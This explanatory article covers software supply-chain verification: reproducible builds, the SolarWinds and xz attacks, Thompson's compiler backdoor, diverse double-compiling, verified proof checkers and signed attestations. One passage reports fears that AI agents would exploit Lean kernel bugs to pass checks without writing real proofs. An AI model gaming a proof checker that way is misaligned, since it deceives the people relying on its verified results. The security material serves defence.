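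The machine time is affordable. At ten US cents per core-hour, rechecking the libsignal proof would cost about $13, and rechecking all 123 libraries about $360. A human reader's time would cost far more. At 200 lines an hour, reading the 26,000 lines that the libsignal theorem depends on would take 130 hours, more than three working weeks. Few people who just want to send a message will read that much, and few could judge a model of an ARM processor if they did.

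One careful check can serve everyone who has the same file, so it makes sense for someone other than the user to do it. A Linux distribution could check each proof once before it ships a package. A university group with one 24-core machine could check all 123 libraries in about a week, and several groups could repeat the work independently. They could also divide the reading, with processor specialists reviewing the instruction-set model and others reviewing the statements about each program.

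Hosted checking already exists, but only for small proofs. Axiom Math's *comparator* describes an online service (from a different company than Axiom) that runs Comparator on a statement and a proposed proof. It supports only Lean 4.21, and code written for other versions may fail. Xin and colleagues' main service, also from Axiom Math, doesn't generally accept projects with several files, which rules out the large binary proofs. Someone has to set up the machine and run the check for those, and users who don't do it themselves have to rely on that person's report.

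## How can a user confirm which source a binary was built from?

The theorems about lean-zip and SymCrypt apply to source code, so a user who rechecks them still needs evidence that a downloaded file was built from that source. The most direct way to get it is to rebuild the source and check whether the result is byte-for-byte identical to the file.

Rebuilding a program to check its source only works if the build is reproducible. The Reproducible Builds project coordinates most of the work in this area, and its *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate all the specified artifacts bit for bit. The source is usually one revision from version control or a release archive. The environment includes the versions of all dependencies, the configuration flags and any system settings that the build reads. Artifacts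 are the outputs people want, such as executables and packages, but not logs. Whoever claims that a build is reproducible decides which details of the environment matter. A short list is better, since anyone rebuilding the program has to match everything on it.

A build can meet this definition even if nobody has ever repeated it. *Reproducible Build*, a glossary entry from the industry security group OpenSSF, therefore reserves the term "verified reproducible build" for a result that somebody independent has recreated. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) adds that outsiders may have only the published file, and must be able to work out from it which source and environment to use.

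The Linux distribution Debian handles this with `.buildinfo` files, which record the packages installed on the build machine. These files can still be ambiguous. Felix Moessbauer of Siemens found Debian source packages on the archive's mirrors that had the same name and version but different digests (Reproducible Builds, October 2025 report).

### Why two honest builds differ

Debian's *Reproducible builds* lists what may differ between an official build machine and a rebuilder's, including the clock, the processor model, the number of cores, the kernel version, and the order in which the disk lists files. These differences should not affect the output, but with many build tools they do.

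| Cause | How it gets into the file | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | Compilers, archive tools and documentation generators record the time of the build | Leave the time out, or take a fixed time from the variable `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` |
| File order | A tool adds files to an archive in whatever order the disk lists them | Sort the names first |
| Paths | The compiler records the directory in which it ran | Record relative paths, or always use the same directory |
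| Parallelism | Tasks finish in a different order each time, and a later step joins their results in that order | Sort the results before joining them |
| Randomness | A tool invents random names, or reads a hash table whose order changes with each run | Use a fixed seed, or sort |
| Embedded signatures | Many signature algorithms use a new random number each time | Sign at the very end, and compare the files without their signatures |

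*Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga, 2025) reports that timestamps accounted for 30% of 422 issues that Debian's contributors had documented by November 2023, randomness for 17% and paths for 16%.

Signatures are hardest to deal with when they come in the middle of a build. *Attestable builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of phone firmware, whose build signs the boot loader and then packs it into a larger image. The signature affects everything built after it, and the key may be inside a hardware device that no outsider can use. Making the random number used in signing predictable would seem to solve part of the problem, but doing this carelessly can reveal the private key.

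### Two builds of one compressed file

Drexel and colleagues found a simple case in fwupd, the standard program for updating device firmware on Linux. Its build used a Python script to compress a file in gzip format, which stores a timestamp in bytes 5 to 8.

Suppose two people build the same version of such a program on 28 May 2026, one at 20:26:40 UTC and the other an hour later. Their compressed files start like this:

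```
first builder:         1f 8b 08 00   00 a5 18 6a   ...
second builder:        1f 8b 08 00   10 b3 18 6a   ...
both, after the fix:   1f 8b 08 00   00 00 00 00   ...
```

The second group of four bytes is the number of seconds since the start of 1970, lowest byte first. It is 1,780,000,000 for the first builder and 3,600 more for the second. The files differ in two bytes and unpack to the same contents, but their SHA-256 digests are unrelated. The digests of the finished packages also differ, because each package contains one of these files.

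The builders can't tell from the digests alone whether the packages differ because of a recorded time or a back door. They can run diffoscope, which unpacks both packages layer by layer and displays the differences, to see that only the time differs. Drexel and colleagues' patch to fwupd fixes this permanently by no longer recording the time. In the example, both builders then get four zero bytes instead, so their files and digests are identical. Anyone else who builds that version can compare their digest with this one, without having to interpret any differences.

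### Debian's rates and its new rule

Debian's contributors run two kinds of test. The older one builds each package twice under deliberately different conditions. The newer one, reproduce.debian.net, rebuilds each published package in a recreation of its recorded build environment and compares the result with the published file. Packages pass the newer test more easily, but only the newer test can expose a compromised build server, because the older one does not check the file that users download.

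The figures below are for the newer test and come from the slides of two talks, *reproduce.debian.net rebuilding what is distributed from ftp.debian* (Reproducible Builds, 2025) and *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026). Trixie is Debian 13, and forky is the next release.

| Packages | July 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trixie, 64-bit x86 | 96.5% | 95.6% |
| Trixie, independent of processor | 92.6% | 91.7% |
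| Trixie security updates, 64-bit x86 | not tested | 82.7% |
| Forky, 64-bit x86 | not tested | 97.2% |
| Forky, independent of processor | not tested | 98.3% |

The low rate for security updates is based on only 15 source packages, so it could change quickly. It is still unfortunate, since users are told to install these updates as soon as possible.

In May 2026, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Packages reach a release through a staging area called testing. Debian's software now keeps out new packages that can't be reproduced and updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Packages in testing that were already unreproducible can stay for now. In a follow-up message, Gevers (2026) invited maintainers who can't fix a package to apply for an exception.

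The rule makes an attack on Debian's build servers harder. If an attacker alters a package that used to be reproducible, the rebuild no longer matches and the package is held back. But 512 source packages in forky were already failing on 64-bit x86 when Levsen gave his talk, and tampering with one of those would look like the same failure. According to the documentation of rebuilderd, the software behind the newer test, a failed rebuild is more likely to mean a non-deterministic build than an attack. That is surely true, so an attack on one of the last few per cent of packages would be easy to dismiss, and those packages matter more than their number suggests.

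Reproducibility rates vary widely across other collections of software. The February report from Reproducible Builds (2026) quotes a rate of over 90% for more than 80,000 packages in Nix, a package manager designed around precisely specified build environments. It also covers Oreofe Solarin's study of 2,000 GitHub repositories with instructions for building a Docker container image. Only 56% produced an image, and 2.7% of those were reproducible without changes to the build configuration. After such changes, 78.7% still weren't. In August, Cannon (2026) pointed out in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* that Python's public package index has no defined way to do reproducible builds.

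### Who rebuilds, and who looks at the results

A publisher's own rebuild is weak evidence for someone who distrusts the publisher. In May 2026, Levsen counted five or six rebuilders for Debian, up from three the previous July. He also counted about five for Arch Linux and one for Fedora. He asked his audience to set up more so that they would not have to put all their trust in him.

The equipment needed to rebuild packages is affordable. Drexel and colleagues used two larger virtual machines to work through the backlog, then ran their Arch rebuilder on a refurbished PC with 16 GB of memory, though some packages need at least 32 GB. The rebuilder also revealed that sixteen packages related to Certbot, which millions of people use to manage web certificates, had mistakenly been built with a different version of a dependency from the one their build instructions specified.

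Debian users can run `debian-repro-status` to see how many of their installed packages are reproducible. In Levsen's example, 60 of 2,268 were not. The command looks up somebody else's results, so the user still has to trust the rebuilder.

*repro-threshold v0.1.0 released* (kpcyrd, November 2025) announces an experimental tool that spreads that trust across several rebuilders. The user chooses the rebuilders and a threshold, and Debian's package manager then installs only files that at least that many rebuilders have confirmed in signed statements. With five rebuilders and a threshold of three, an attacker who controls Debian's build server would also need three of the five to confirm a file falsely. The tool has a "blindly trust" list for packages that nobody can reproduce yet. kpcyrd's example is the Linux kernel, which is a large exception for a user who wants to know what is running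 on their machine.

Probably very few users compare digests with an independent build, though nobody seems to have counted them. Méndez Veiga and Hänggi wrote in *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (October 2025) that, as far as they knew, no package manager or app store used reproducibility results yet, and that reproducible builds don't benefit end users without such use. Debian's rule is therefore more important than any tool for individuals, because it protects people who have never heard of a digest, though they have to trust Debian to apply it.

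### Rebuilding an old version

A user checking a file that is several years old may find that the build no longer works. Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, tested this on F-Droid, a store for open-source Android apps. They tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions, published since 2018, that F-Droid had once confirmed as reproducible, using environments as close as possible to the original ones.

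Of the sampled builds, 83.7% still ran, and 94% of those gave identical files, so roughly 79% of the original sample passed. Missing dependencies caused about three quarters of the failed builds, and in another 10% the source code was no longer available. Among the builds that still ran, age had little effect on the output. These failures are a reason to keep copies of everything a build downloads.

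The same problem can appear within weeks. In May 2026 a user who signs as cen noticed that an official rebuilder listed Arch Linux's `grep` as reproducible, while his own rebuild didn't match. The build downloads translations from a website, and these had changed. *Grep not actually reproducible on Arch* (cen, 2026) quotes kpcyrd's reply that the earlier confirmations were still good, because trusted rebuilders had matched the file soon after its release. This becomes a problem when somebody wants to prove the match again to an auditor and can't. A source proof can still be rechecked later, provided somebody keeps the right version of the proof checker.

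### SolarWinds and xz

Two well-known attacks show what a rebuild can catch. In 2020, attackers took over a build server at SolarWinds, a company that sells network-management software, and used it to add code to the product's updates. Hugenroth and colleagues note that the source repository never changed, so reviewing it would not have revealed the added code. Investigators found the alteration by examining the build machines, after many companies and government agencies had installed the altered updates.

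SolarWinds could have detected the added code before shipping by building the same source again on a clean machine and comparing the two files, but only if its builds were normally identical. Otherwise, the added code would have been one difference among many. Customers couldn't have done this check because they didn't have the source.

The attack on xz, a compression package in most Linux distributions, happened at an earlier stage. A maintainer using the name Jia Tan spent about three years gaining the project's trust, then put a malicious build file in the release archive of source code that distributions download, but not in the public repository. When a distribution built the package, this file added a back door that could let attackers run commands on servers through the remote-login program OpenSSH. Andres Freund discovered it by chance in March 2024 while investigating a minor performance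 problem.

Rebuilding from the release archive would have produced the same bytes, including the back door, so every rebuilder would have reported a match. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the difference, but people seldom did this, partly because release archives legitimately contain generated files that the repository lacks. Building directly from the repository would also have exposed the difference. Julien Malka has argued that NixOS, the distribution based on Nix, could have detected the attack with the help of reproducible builds. Arch Linux has since moved to more transparent sources, a decision its packagers explain in the talk *transparent sources for arch linux packages*. For Debian, Lucas Nussbaum has launched the service Debaudit, which checks source packages rather than binaries.

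The back door was in liblzma, the library whose decoder functions Shlyakhtun and colleagues later worked on. If somebody had proved the repository's decoder correct in 2023, the proof would have been valid, but distributions would still have shipped the back door. The proof and the build have to use the same source, including the build scripts.

### Joining a rebuild to a proof

Matching digests are evidence that the declared source and tools produce this file, but not that the file is correct. When LLVM turned a 16-byte update into a store that could overwrite unrelated memory, everyone who compiled that code with the same version would have got the same faulty instruction and the same digest. A malicious compiler can also produce matching files if all the rebuilders use it.

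A verified compiler and a source proof supply what the rebuild lacks. Let S be the source, C the compiler with its settings, F the file on the user's disk and φ the property that the user wants. The argument needs three facts:

1. S is safe, and every behaviour in Beh(S) has φ. This comes from the source proof.
2. If S is safe and C(S) = B, then Beh(B) ⊆ Beh(S), for any output B. This is the verified compiler's theorem.
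3. C(S) = F. This comes from running the build again and comparing digests.

If we take B to be F, facts 2 and 3 give Beh(F) ⊆ Beh(S), so by fact 1 every behaviour of F has φ. Without fact 1, the user has a faithful translation of a program that may be wrong. Without fact 2, the compiler may have broken a correct program. Without fact 3, facts 1 and 2 may apply to a file other than F.

Translation validation replaces fact 2 with a result about one particular output, B₀. The user then needs F = B₀, which they can check by comparing digests if the people who ran the validator have published theirs. A reproducible build is still useful, because somebody who compiles seL4 with the recorded compiler and settings and gets exactly the bytes that the validator checked can rely on the earlier result instead of repeating the check. Similarly, the theorem for xv6 also applies to a user's own build if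 it reproduces the original bytes.

lean-zip already has fact 1, and a reproducible build could supply fact 3. That would rule out tampering by the build server or distributor, provided the rebuild starts from the revision that Lean checked. The user would still have to trust Lean's compiler and clang, since fact 2 is missing for both. CompCert supplies fact 2 only as far as assembly, so CakeML fits this argument better. No project seems to have published all three facts for a widely used desktop program.

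Rebuilding also requires the full set of build tools, a deterministic environment and about as much computing power as the original build, according to Ron and Monperrus (2026) in *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*. They and others therefore want to certify a build without repeating it.

### Apps from a phone's store

Android installs only signed apps, and an independent builder doesn't have the developer's key. The builder can still check an ordinary signed app, because the signature is over a digest of the app's contents. They copy the developer's signature onto their own build, and if it is valid there, the contents match. When an app on F-Droid is marked as reproducible, F-Droid compares its own build with the developer's in this general way and refuses to publish the app if they differ.

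Google's Play Store can change an app after the developer uploads it, which makes the app harder to match to its source. Signal publishes a script that compares its Android app with a build from source and allows for certain expected differences, such as the signing information. In October 2025 the Reproducible Builds report quoted Greyson Parrelli, a Signal developer, on a new problem. The store had begun adding attributes for languages and resources to some XML files inside the app. Parrelli didn't want the script to skip whole files, and saw no reasonable option except to have it examine the differences in more detail.

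He was right to be reluctant, because somebody could hide a change in any difference that the script ignores. The script therefore needs a narrow rule for what the store may add. A more complicated script is also harder for users to read, and they have to trust it as they do the script that copies a binary's bytes into a theorem.

Even an exact match wouldn't extend DeepMind's theorem about libsignal to the phone, because that theorem is about a different binary.

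Checking an app is harder still on an iPhone. Apple encrypts the apps it distributes through the App Store, so the downloaded file can't match anything that a developer or user builds. The phone decrypts the code when it runs the app, but its owner normally can't copy the decrypted code. Anyone who wants to compare the code usually has to extract it from a jailbroken phone, one with Apple's restrictions bypassed, and then allow for Apple's changes to the package. A specialist might do this for one version of Signal, but an ordinary user has no practical way to check the copy on their own phone.

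## What if the compiler or the proof checker was itself tampered with?

Comparing a rebuilt file with the published one exposes a compromised build server only if the rebuilder's own compiler has not been tampered with. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained in his Turing Award lecture how a compiler could insert a back door that does not appear in any source file.

Thompson's lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) builds on a harmless example. C programmers write `\n` for the new-line character. The C compiler is itself a C program, and its code for handling `\n` returns `'\n'`. The number that represents a new line is nowhere in that code, so each new compiler gets it from the binary of the previous one.

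Suppose somebody wants to add `\v`, the vertical tab. The existing compiler doesn't recognise it, so they write its number, 11, in the compiler's source, compile that, and install the result. They can then change 11 to `'\v'` and compile again. From then on, the compiler's binary supplies the number, which is no longer in the source.

A back door can survive in the same way. Thompson's modified compiler added a second valid password whenever it compiled `login`, the Unix program that checks passwords. When it compiled the compiler's own source, it put both modifications into the new compiler. Thompson could restore the original source after compiling the modified version once. Recompiling both programs would then reproduce the back door, even though their source contained no trace of it.

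Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, reports that Thompson tried this on another group at Bell Labs, which never noticed. *Trusting Trust*, a page of personal notes, gives a different account, in which somebody noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. Outside the laboratory, a virus called Win32.Induc modified installations of the Delphi compiler in 2009 so that they infected every program they compiled.

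Rebuilding a program with the same tools doesn't expose a tampered compiler, because everyone who rebuilds it gets the same tampered file. GCC's standard self-test, in which the compiler compiles itself repeatedly until two results match, has the same weakness.

### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler's method brings in an unrelated compiler. It involves three compilers:

- A is the binary under suspicion. Its published source is s_A.
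- P is A's "parent", the compiler that supposedly produced A. The check uses only its source, s_P, which is often an older version of s_A or identical to it.
- T is a different compiler that can compile s_P.

Write c(s, X) for the file that compiler X produces from source s. The procedure is:

1. Compile the parent's source with T. The result is stage1 = c(s_P, T).
2. Compile A's source with that result. This gives stage2 = c(s_A, stage1).
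3. Compare stage2 with A, bit for bit.

The instructions in stage1 will normally differ from those in P, because different compilers produced them. But both files are translations of s_P, so they should do the same thing when run on s_A. Wheeler compares this to compiling a program that prints the value of 2 + 2. Two compilers will turn it into different files, but both files print 4. Here the program is a compiler, so its output is another compiler.

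If A contains Thompson's back door, the comparison fails. T doesn't add the back door to stage1, and neither source file contains it, so it can't get into stage2.

If stage2 and A are identical, A correctly implements s_A. Wheeler proved this from explicit assumptions, using an automatic theorem prover and a separate proof checker that has its own soundness proof. The main assumption is that T compiles s_P correctly and contains no malicious code that affects this check. T may be slow or contain a back door for some other program. The computer that runs the check and the program that compares the files must also be trustworthy. A second theorem gives conditions under which the two files should match, including that the compiler defined by s_P is deterministic.

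A match is no evidence that the source is harmless, so somebody still has to read s_A and s_P.

With the comparison, an attacker has to tamper with both A and T, and with every other compiler that anyone might use for the check. If everyone always compiled with T instead, anyone who tampered with T would control everything compiled with it. Wheeler suggests using a verified compiler as T, since it doesn't matter if T produces slow code.

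He tried the method on two small Lisp compilers, one of which contained a deliberate back door. Only the clean compiler matched, and the differences in the other showed code that checked for a login program. A mismatch can also occur without tampering. The small C compiler tcc stored certain 10-byte numbers in 12 bytes without setting the last two, so its output varied with whatever was in memory.

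The largest test was on GCC 3.0.4, with Intel's C compiler as T. It failed at first, partly because GCC's build copied a library from an earlier stage instead of rebuilding it, so the finished compiler contained output from two compilers. After Wheeler fixed the build, the files matched exactly.

This showed that the method works on a large compiler, but it didn't show that the GCC people were using was free of tampering. Wheeler had to build a GCC for the test because the Linux distribution Fedora hadn't recorded enough information to reproduce its own. He also left the assembler, the linker and the C library out of the check. A suitable T has since become harder to find. GCC has needed a C++ compiler since version 4.8, so CompCert, which compiles only C, could at best compile an older GCC as a first step.

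### Building a compiler from a few hundred bytes

Bootstrappable builds are meant to produce a compiler that has not been tampered with. They start from a binary "seed" small enough for a person to inspect, and build everything else from source.

The Linux distribution Guix is the best-known example. According to its manual, its packages originally depended on about 250 MB of ready-made binaries, which nobody could realistically audit. The project's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* announced in 2023 that more than 22,000 packages traced back to a program of 357 bytes.

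That program, hex0, converts pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes. If its input contains `58`, it writes the byte 58, which an x86 processor executes as an instruction to take a value off the stack. People can write a slightly better assembler in this notation, build it with hex0, and then use it to build the next tool. After several such steps they have M2-Planet, a compiler for a subset of C. M2-Planet builds GNU Mes, which compiles tcc. tcc then compiles an old version of GCC, which is used to build newer ones.

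StageX's *Understanding Full-Source Bootstrapping* describes a similar chain that starts from a 181-byte seed and builds GCC 13.1, then LLVM, Rust and Go. Zakaria's *A C++ toolchain from 357 bytes, in Bazel* (August 2026) adds a chain for Google's build tool Bazel. Zakaria finished the chain with the help of a language model. Its clang 22.1.8 built the widely used C++ library Abseil, which passed all 236 tests that he ran.

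| Build | Seed | What it reaches | Other ready-made software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guix, originally | 250 MB | The whole distribution | Linux kernel |
| Guix, 2023 | 357 bytes | Over 22,000 packages | A 25 MiB Guile interpreter; Linux kernel |
| StageX | 181 bytes | GCC 13.1, LLVM, Rust, Go | Container software; Linux kernel |
| Zakaria, 2026 | 357 bytes | clang 22.1.8 | The `bash` shell; Bazel; Linux kernel |

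The last column matters because any of that software could alter a file between two steps. StageX claims to eliminate Thompson's attack entirely, which is an overstatement. At least two of its maintainers build each package on different hardware and compare digests, but if they all run the same tampered kernel, the digests will match.

On x86 computers, you can start without an operating system, from a tiny kernel also written in hex0. According to a July 2024 message in the Reproducible Builds mailing-list thread *GNU Mes 0.27 released*, support was still incomplete for newer machines, which start up with UEFI firmware, and package managers can't use this method directly because they always need an extra seed to run themselves.

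A small seed also doesn't make the source above it trustworthy. The xz back door was in a source archive, and even a perfectly bootstrapped compiler would have compiled it faithfully. But a bootstrapped compiler is a good choice for T, because tampering with GCC's distributed binaries would not have affected it.

### What a proof about the bytes changes

A verified compiler is still vulnerable to Thompson's attack if its proof covers only its source code, as CompCert's does. CakeML is better protected because its proof also covers the bytes of the bootstrapped compiler.

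A proof about a compiled program also guards against a tampered compiler. Suppose the theorem is that a `login` binary lets a user in only if they enter the stored password. If the compiler has added a second password, the theorem is false for that binary, and a sound checker won't accept any proof of it.

This protection covers only the property in the theorem. The back door doesn't make `login` crash, so a theorem that `login` never crashes, like those for the OSS-Fuzz libraries, could still have a valid proof.

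The proof checker then becomes the obvious target. A tampered compiler could alter the checker, as Thompson's altered `login`, so that the checker accepts one particular false proof and otherwise works normally. Lean's official kernel, for example, is a C++ program, so its users rely on the compiler that built their copy.

### Proof checkers with proofs of their own

One remedy is to verify the checker down to its machine code. *Self-compilation and self-verification* (Kumar, 2016) proves in HOL4, assuming a form of set theory, that the HOL Light prover's rules of higher-order logic can't be used to derive a contradiction. It then verifies an implementation of those rules and shows how to carry the result down to machine code with CakeML. Candle, a later version of HOL Light built on CakeML, has a soundness theorem about the machine code that runs.

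Such a theorem takes the compiler out of the checker's trusted base, but the theorem was itself checked by HOL4, which was built with an ordinary ML compiler. Kumar accepts that this regress has to stop somewhere and aims to push it further back. An attacker would now have to make HOL4 accept a false theorem about a different prover, which is much harder than changing one checker's answer.

Candle can check proofs written for HOL Light, such as those for Amazon's cryptographic routines, but not proofs in Rocq or Lean. For Rocq, Monniaux and Boulmé mention a verified implementation of a large part of the kernel, but note that its users would still have to trust OCaml.

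In the summer of 2026, AI models helped people find a series of bugs in Lean's kernel. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says that some people feared AI agents would exploit such bugs to avoid writing real proofs. He has not seen an agent try this without being told to, but he thought verified checkers were the real solution, and he supervised Claude while it wrote one.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a proof checker written in Lean. It comes with a proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't accept a proof of a contradiction if that set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked this proof. Verification hasn't made con-leche slow. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds with eight threads.

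The proof is about con-leche's source, so a fault in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make the binary wrong. Breitner therefore had an AI translate con-leche into Rust, and used Aeneas to prove that the Rust version, con-ron, refines the original algorithm. De Moura argues that Lean's tools and Rust's tools are very unlikely to contain the same bug. His argument is reasonable for accidental bugs, but the usual builds of both checkers use LLVM. An attacker who controlled LLVM could tamper with both, unless somebody compiled one with GCC or another unrelated compiler.

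Since version 4.35, the command `lake check --paranoid` has rechecked a Lean project with con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean as well as the official kernel.

### Several checkers on several machines

The most thorough use of this approach so far was in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that within a day, dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same export file, a plain record of the complete proof. The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers written in other programming languages all accepted the file.

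*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives one participant's results. Nanoda checked the full export in less than 28 minutes, so rechecking a proof larger than the one about libsignal is practical, though compiling it takes longer. Sutherland also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies, which would expose a change to the library on his machine. He ran the checks with Claude Code, and Claude wrote con-leche, so a reader who distrusts Claude would also want results from people who used neither tool.

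The results table of the Lean Kernel Arena lists many checkers, including programs in Rust, Haskell, C# and TeX, a typesetting language, but some are more independent than others. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean derives directly from the official C++ kernel and probably shares some of its bugs. Carneiro (2026), in *Lean4Lean*, has proved parts of it correct, and the work exposed a bug that could have let it accept a false theorem.

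Checkers that share no code can still fail on the same inputs. Wheeler discusses an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which programmers separately implemented the same specification. Their programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict, probably because some parts of a specification are hard for everybody. Wheeler argues that this hardly affects diverse double-compiling, because nobody writes a self-reproducing back door by accident. It matters more for proof checkers, because an attacker needs only one honest mistake. The kernel bug behind the Collatz "disproof" was in the handling of nested inductive types. An earlier version of *Lean4Lean* (2024) lists these among the features that the original soundness proof for Lean's logic does not cover.

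A hostile author can fool several checkers even if they have no bug in common. Lean (2026) reports that Kumar combined that kernel bug with an unrelated one in nanoda, so that a single proof fooled both. The author must find another bug for each additional checker, and a verified checker such as con-leche should have far fewer to find.

Some faults would affect every checker. If the logic itself were inconsistent, correct checkers would all accept false theorems, and the proofs about con-leche and HOL Light wouldn't rule this out because they assume set theory. The external Lean checkers also read the same export file. A tampered exporter could replace a difficult statement with a trivial one in both the author's file and the user's, and the comparison would still succeed. Somebody could catch this by printing the statement from the export with an independent tool and reading it.

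The checkers may also run on the same operating system and processor. Thompson warned that a back door in a processor's microcode, the low-level code that controls how it carries out instructions, would be almost impossible to detect. Running one checker on Linux with an Intel processor and another on a different operating system with an ARM processor would force an attacker to tamper with both.

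## What does a signed statement about a proof tell the user?

A user who relies on someone else's check of a proof or a build needs to know what that person checked and whether the result applies to the file the user has.

SLSA's *Software attestations* explains that an ordinary signature on a file conveys a single fact, which the signer and user have to agree on beforehand. A signature from a distribution might mean "we built this" or "we tested this", and the user can't tell which from the signature alone. A software attestation includes the claim itself, so the signature only has to identify who made it.

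SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry standard for protecting software on its way to the user. It recommends the record format of in-toto, an open-source project. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a record has three main parts:

- `subject`: the files that the claim is about, each with its digest
- `predicateType`: an identifier for the kind of claim, such as a build record or a list of components
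- `predicate`: the content of the claim, in the form that the type prescribes

A signed wrapper called DSSE goes around all this.

Tools match a file to a record only by digest. A record may give several digests of one file, computed with different hash functions, and a single match is enough. This is a weakness if one of the functions is broken. For example, a hostile author can make two files with the same SHA-1 digest, have the harmless one checked, and ship the other. The specification leaves the signer and user to agree on acceptable functions, so a user's tool should require a match on SHA-256 or an equally strong function.

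The signing software doesn't check the claim. Red Hat's tutorial *Provenance and attestations* has readers sign an empty claim of an invented type, which it calls meaningless.

### Tying a signature to a name

A valid signature from an unknown key is worthless, and long-lived keys are hard to look after. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids both problems by using keys that last only minutes. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) outlines its three components: Cosign, the signing tool; Fulcio, which issues certificates; and Rekor, the transparency log. They work together like this:

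1. The signer logs in with an identity provider, such as GitHub, and gets a token.
2. Cosign creates a new key pair. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to the signer's identity for about ten minutes.
3. Cosign signs the record and throws the private key away.
4. Rekor adds the signature and certificate to its log, with the time.

The signer can be a person or an automated workflow, which is a script that GitHub runs on its own servers. The user's tool checks that the certificate comes from Fulcio and contains the expected identity, that the signature is valid, and that the log contains the entry. The certificate has normally expired by then, so the tool checks that it was valid at the time recorded in the log.

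A log like Rekor arranges its entries in a tree of digests. With four entries, it computes their digests h₁ to h₄, then H(h₁, h₂) and H(h₃, h₄), and then a root digest from those two. To show that the third entry is in the log, the operator supplies h₄ and H(h₁, h₂). The user computes the root from these and h₃, and compares it with the root that the operator has signed. For a log with a billion entries, the operator supplies only about 30 digests. Anyone who changes an old entry also changes the root, so people who kept an earlier root can detect the change. An operator could still show different roots to different people, who would notice only if they compared them.

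The log also lets signers look for signatures that they didn't make. But it doesn't stop a thief from making one, and the user may install the file before anyone notices. The log also doesn't check whether a claim is true. If a university group signs a false statement about a proof, the entry is permanent evidence of what the group signed, but someone has to recheck the proof to find out that the statement is false. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) adds that the log doesn't record which download site supplied a file. A dishonest site could therefore offer an old version that has known bugs but still has a valid signature.

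### What a verification command checks

GitHub's command-line tool can verify such records:

```
gh attestation verify example.bin \
  --repo example/project \
  --signer-workflow example/project/.github/workflows/build.yml
```

According to *Engineer in Tokyo*, a software engineer's blog, the verification tool computes the file's digest, downloads the matching records, checks the signature and certificate, and compares the expected repository with the one in the certificate. What a user can conclude from a pass depends on the settings, which GitHub's *gh-attestation-verify* describes.

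| Loose setting | What it lets through |
|---|---|
| `--owner` alone | A record from any repository in the organisation |
| `--repo` without a workflow | A record from any workflow in the repository, including one that an intruder added |
| A pattern that matches every branch | A record from an altered copy of the right workflow |
| Any type of claim | A signed list of components instead of a build record |
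| Self-hosted machines allowed | A record from a machine that the project runs, and could have altered, itself |

The signer's exact identity is easy to overlook when checking a signed statement. Sigstore's *cosign Verification of npm Provenance, GitHub Artifact Attestations, and Homebrew Provenance* gives an example command whose pattern doesn't require a particular branch. The commands in *Verify release integrity*, from the small project dfetch, are stricter. They specify the exact release tag, and they also specify the identity provider because another provider could issue a certificate with the same workflow name.

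Until February 2025, GitHub's tool passed a file by default if it had any valid record, according to GitHub's *Recent improvements to Artifact Attestations*. It now looks for a build record unless the user asks for another kind.

GitHub's manual also warns that an attacker who gets into a workflow while it runs can falsify everything in the `predicate`. They can't change the certificate or the logged time. This is tolerable for build records, since the certificate already identifies the repository and the workflow, and the tool can pass a file without the `predicate`. A record of a proof is much more vulnerable because the theorem, the axioms and the checker would all be in the `predicate`. GitHub's remedy is to do the work and the signing in a separate, reusable workflow that the caller can't influence. For proofs, that workflow should run the checker and fill in the record from the checker's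 output.

### SLSA's levels

SLSA (2025) announced version 1.2 in November 2025, and it was still current in June 2026. The build levels are as follows, with the requirements from SLSA's *Build*.

| Level | Requirement | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | Anything |
| L1 | A build record exists, possibly unsigned | Forge the record |
| L2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Tamper with the build while it runs |
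| L3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key away from the build steps | Put a back door in the source or compiler, or break the service itself |

Version 1.2 also added a Source track, which covers how people write, review and manage the source code. No level on either track concerns whether the program is correct, so a file at L3 can have a well-documented history and still crash.

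### Nobody has standardised a record for proofs

There appears to be no standard attestation type for a formal proof, and no widely used software seems to come with such an attestation. SLSA (2023) listed in-toto types for build steps, runtime traces, lists of components, other supply-chain properties and verification summaries. *Kettle* (2026) also mentions code reviews, test results and vulnerability scans. SLSA has two extra ["verified properties"], one for review by two trusted people and one for reproduction by two or more independently operated build services. Anyone can create a new type, and in-toto invites proposals, so the format does not prevent someone from adding a type for proofs.

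Several small projects have part of what is needed. Aver, a language that compiles to WebAssembly (a portable format for machine code), has a verifier that checks a Lean proof against a file's exact bytes. The verifier generates the list of bytes from the file, as a careful user should, and allows only certain axioms. A faster mode skips the final replay of the proof and reports "CHECKED" instead of "CERTIFIED". This distinction would be useful in any record, since "we checked the proof" can mean with or without the replay. But the recipient has to run the verifier, so Aver's package doesn't help someone who wants to rely on another person's check.

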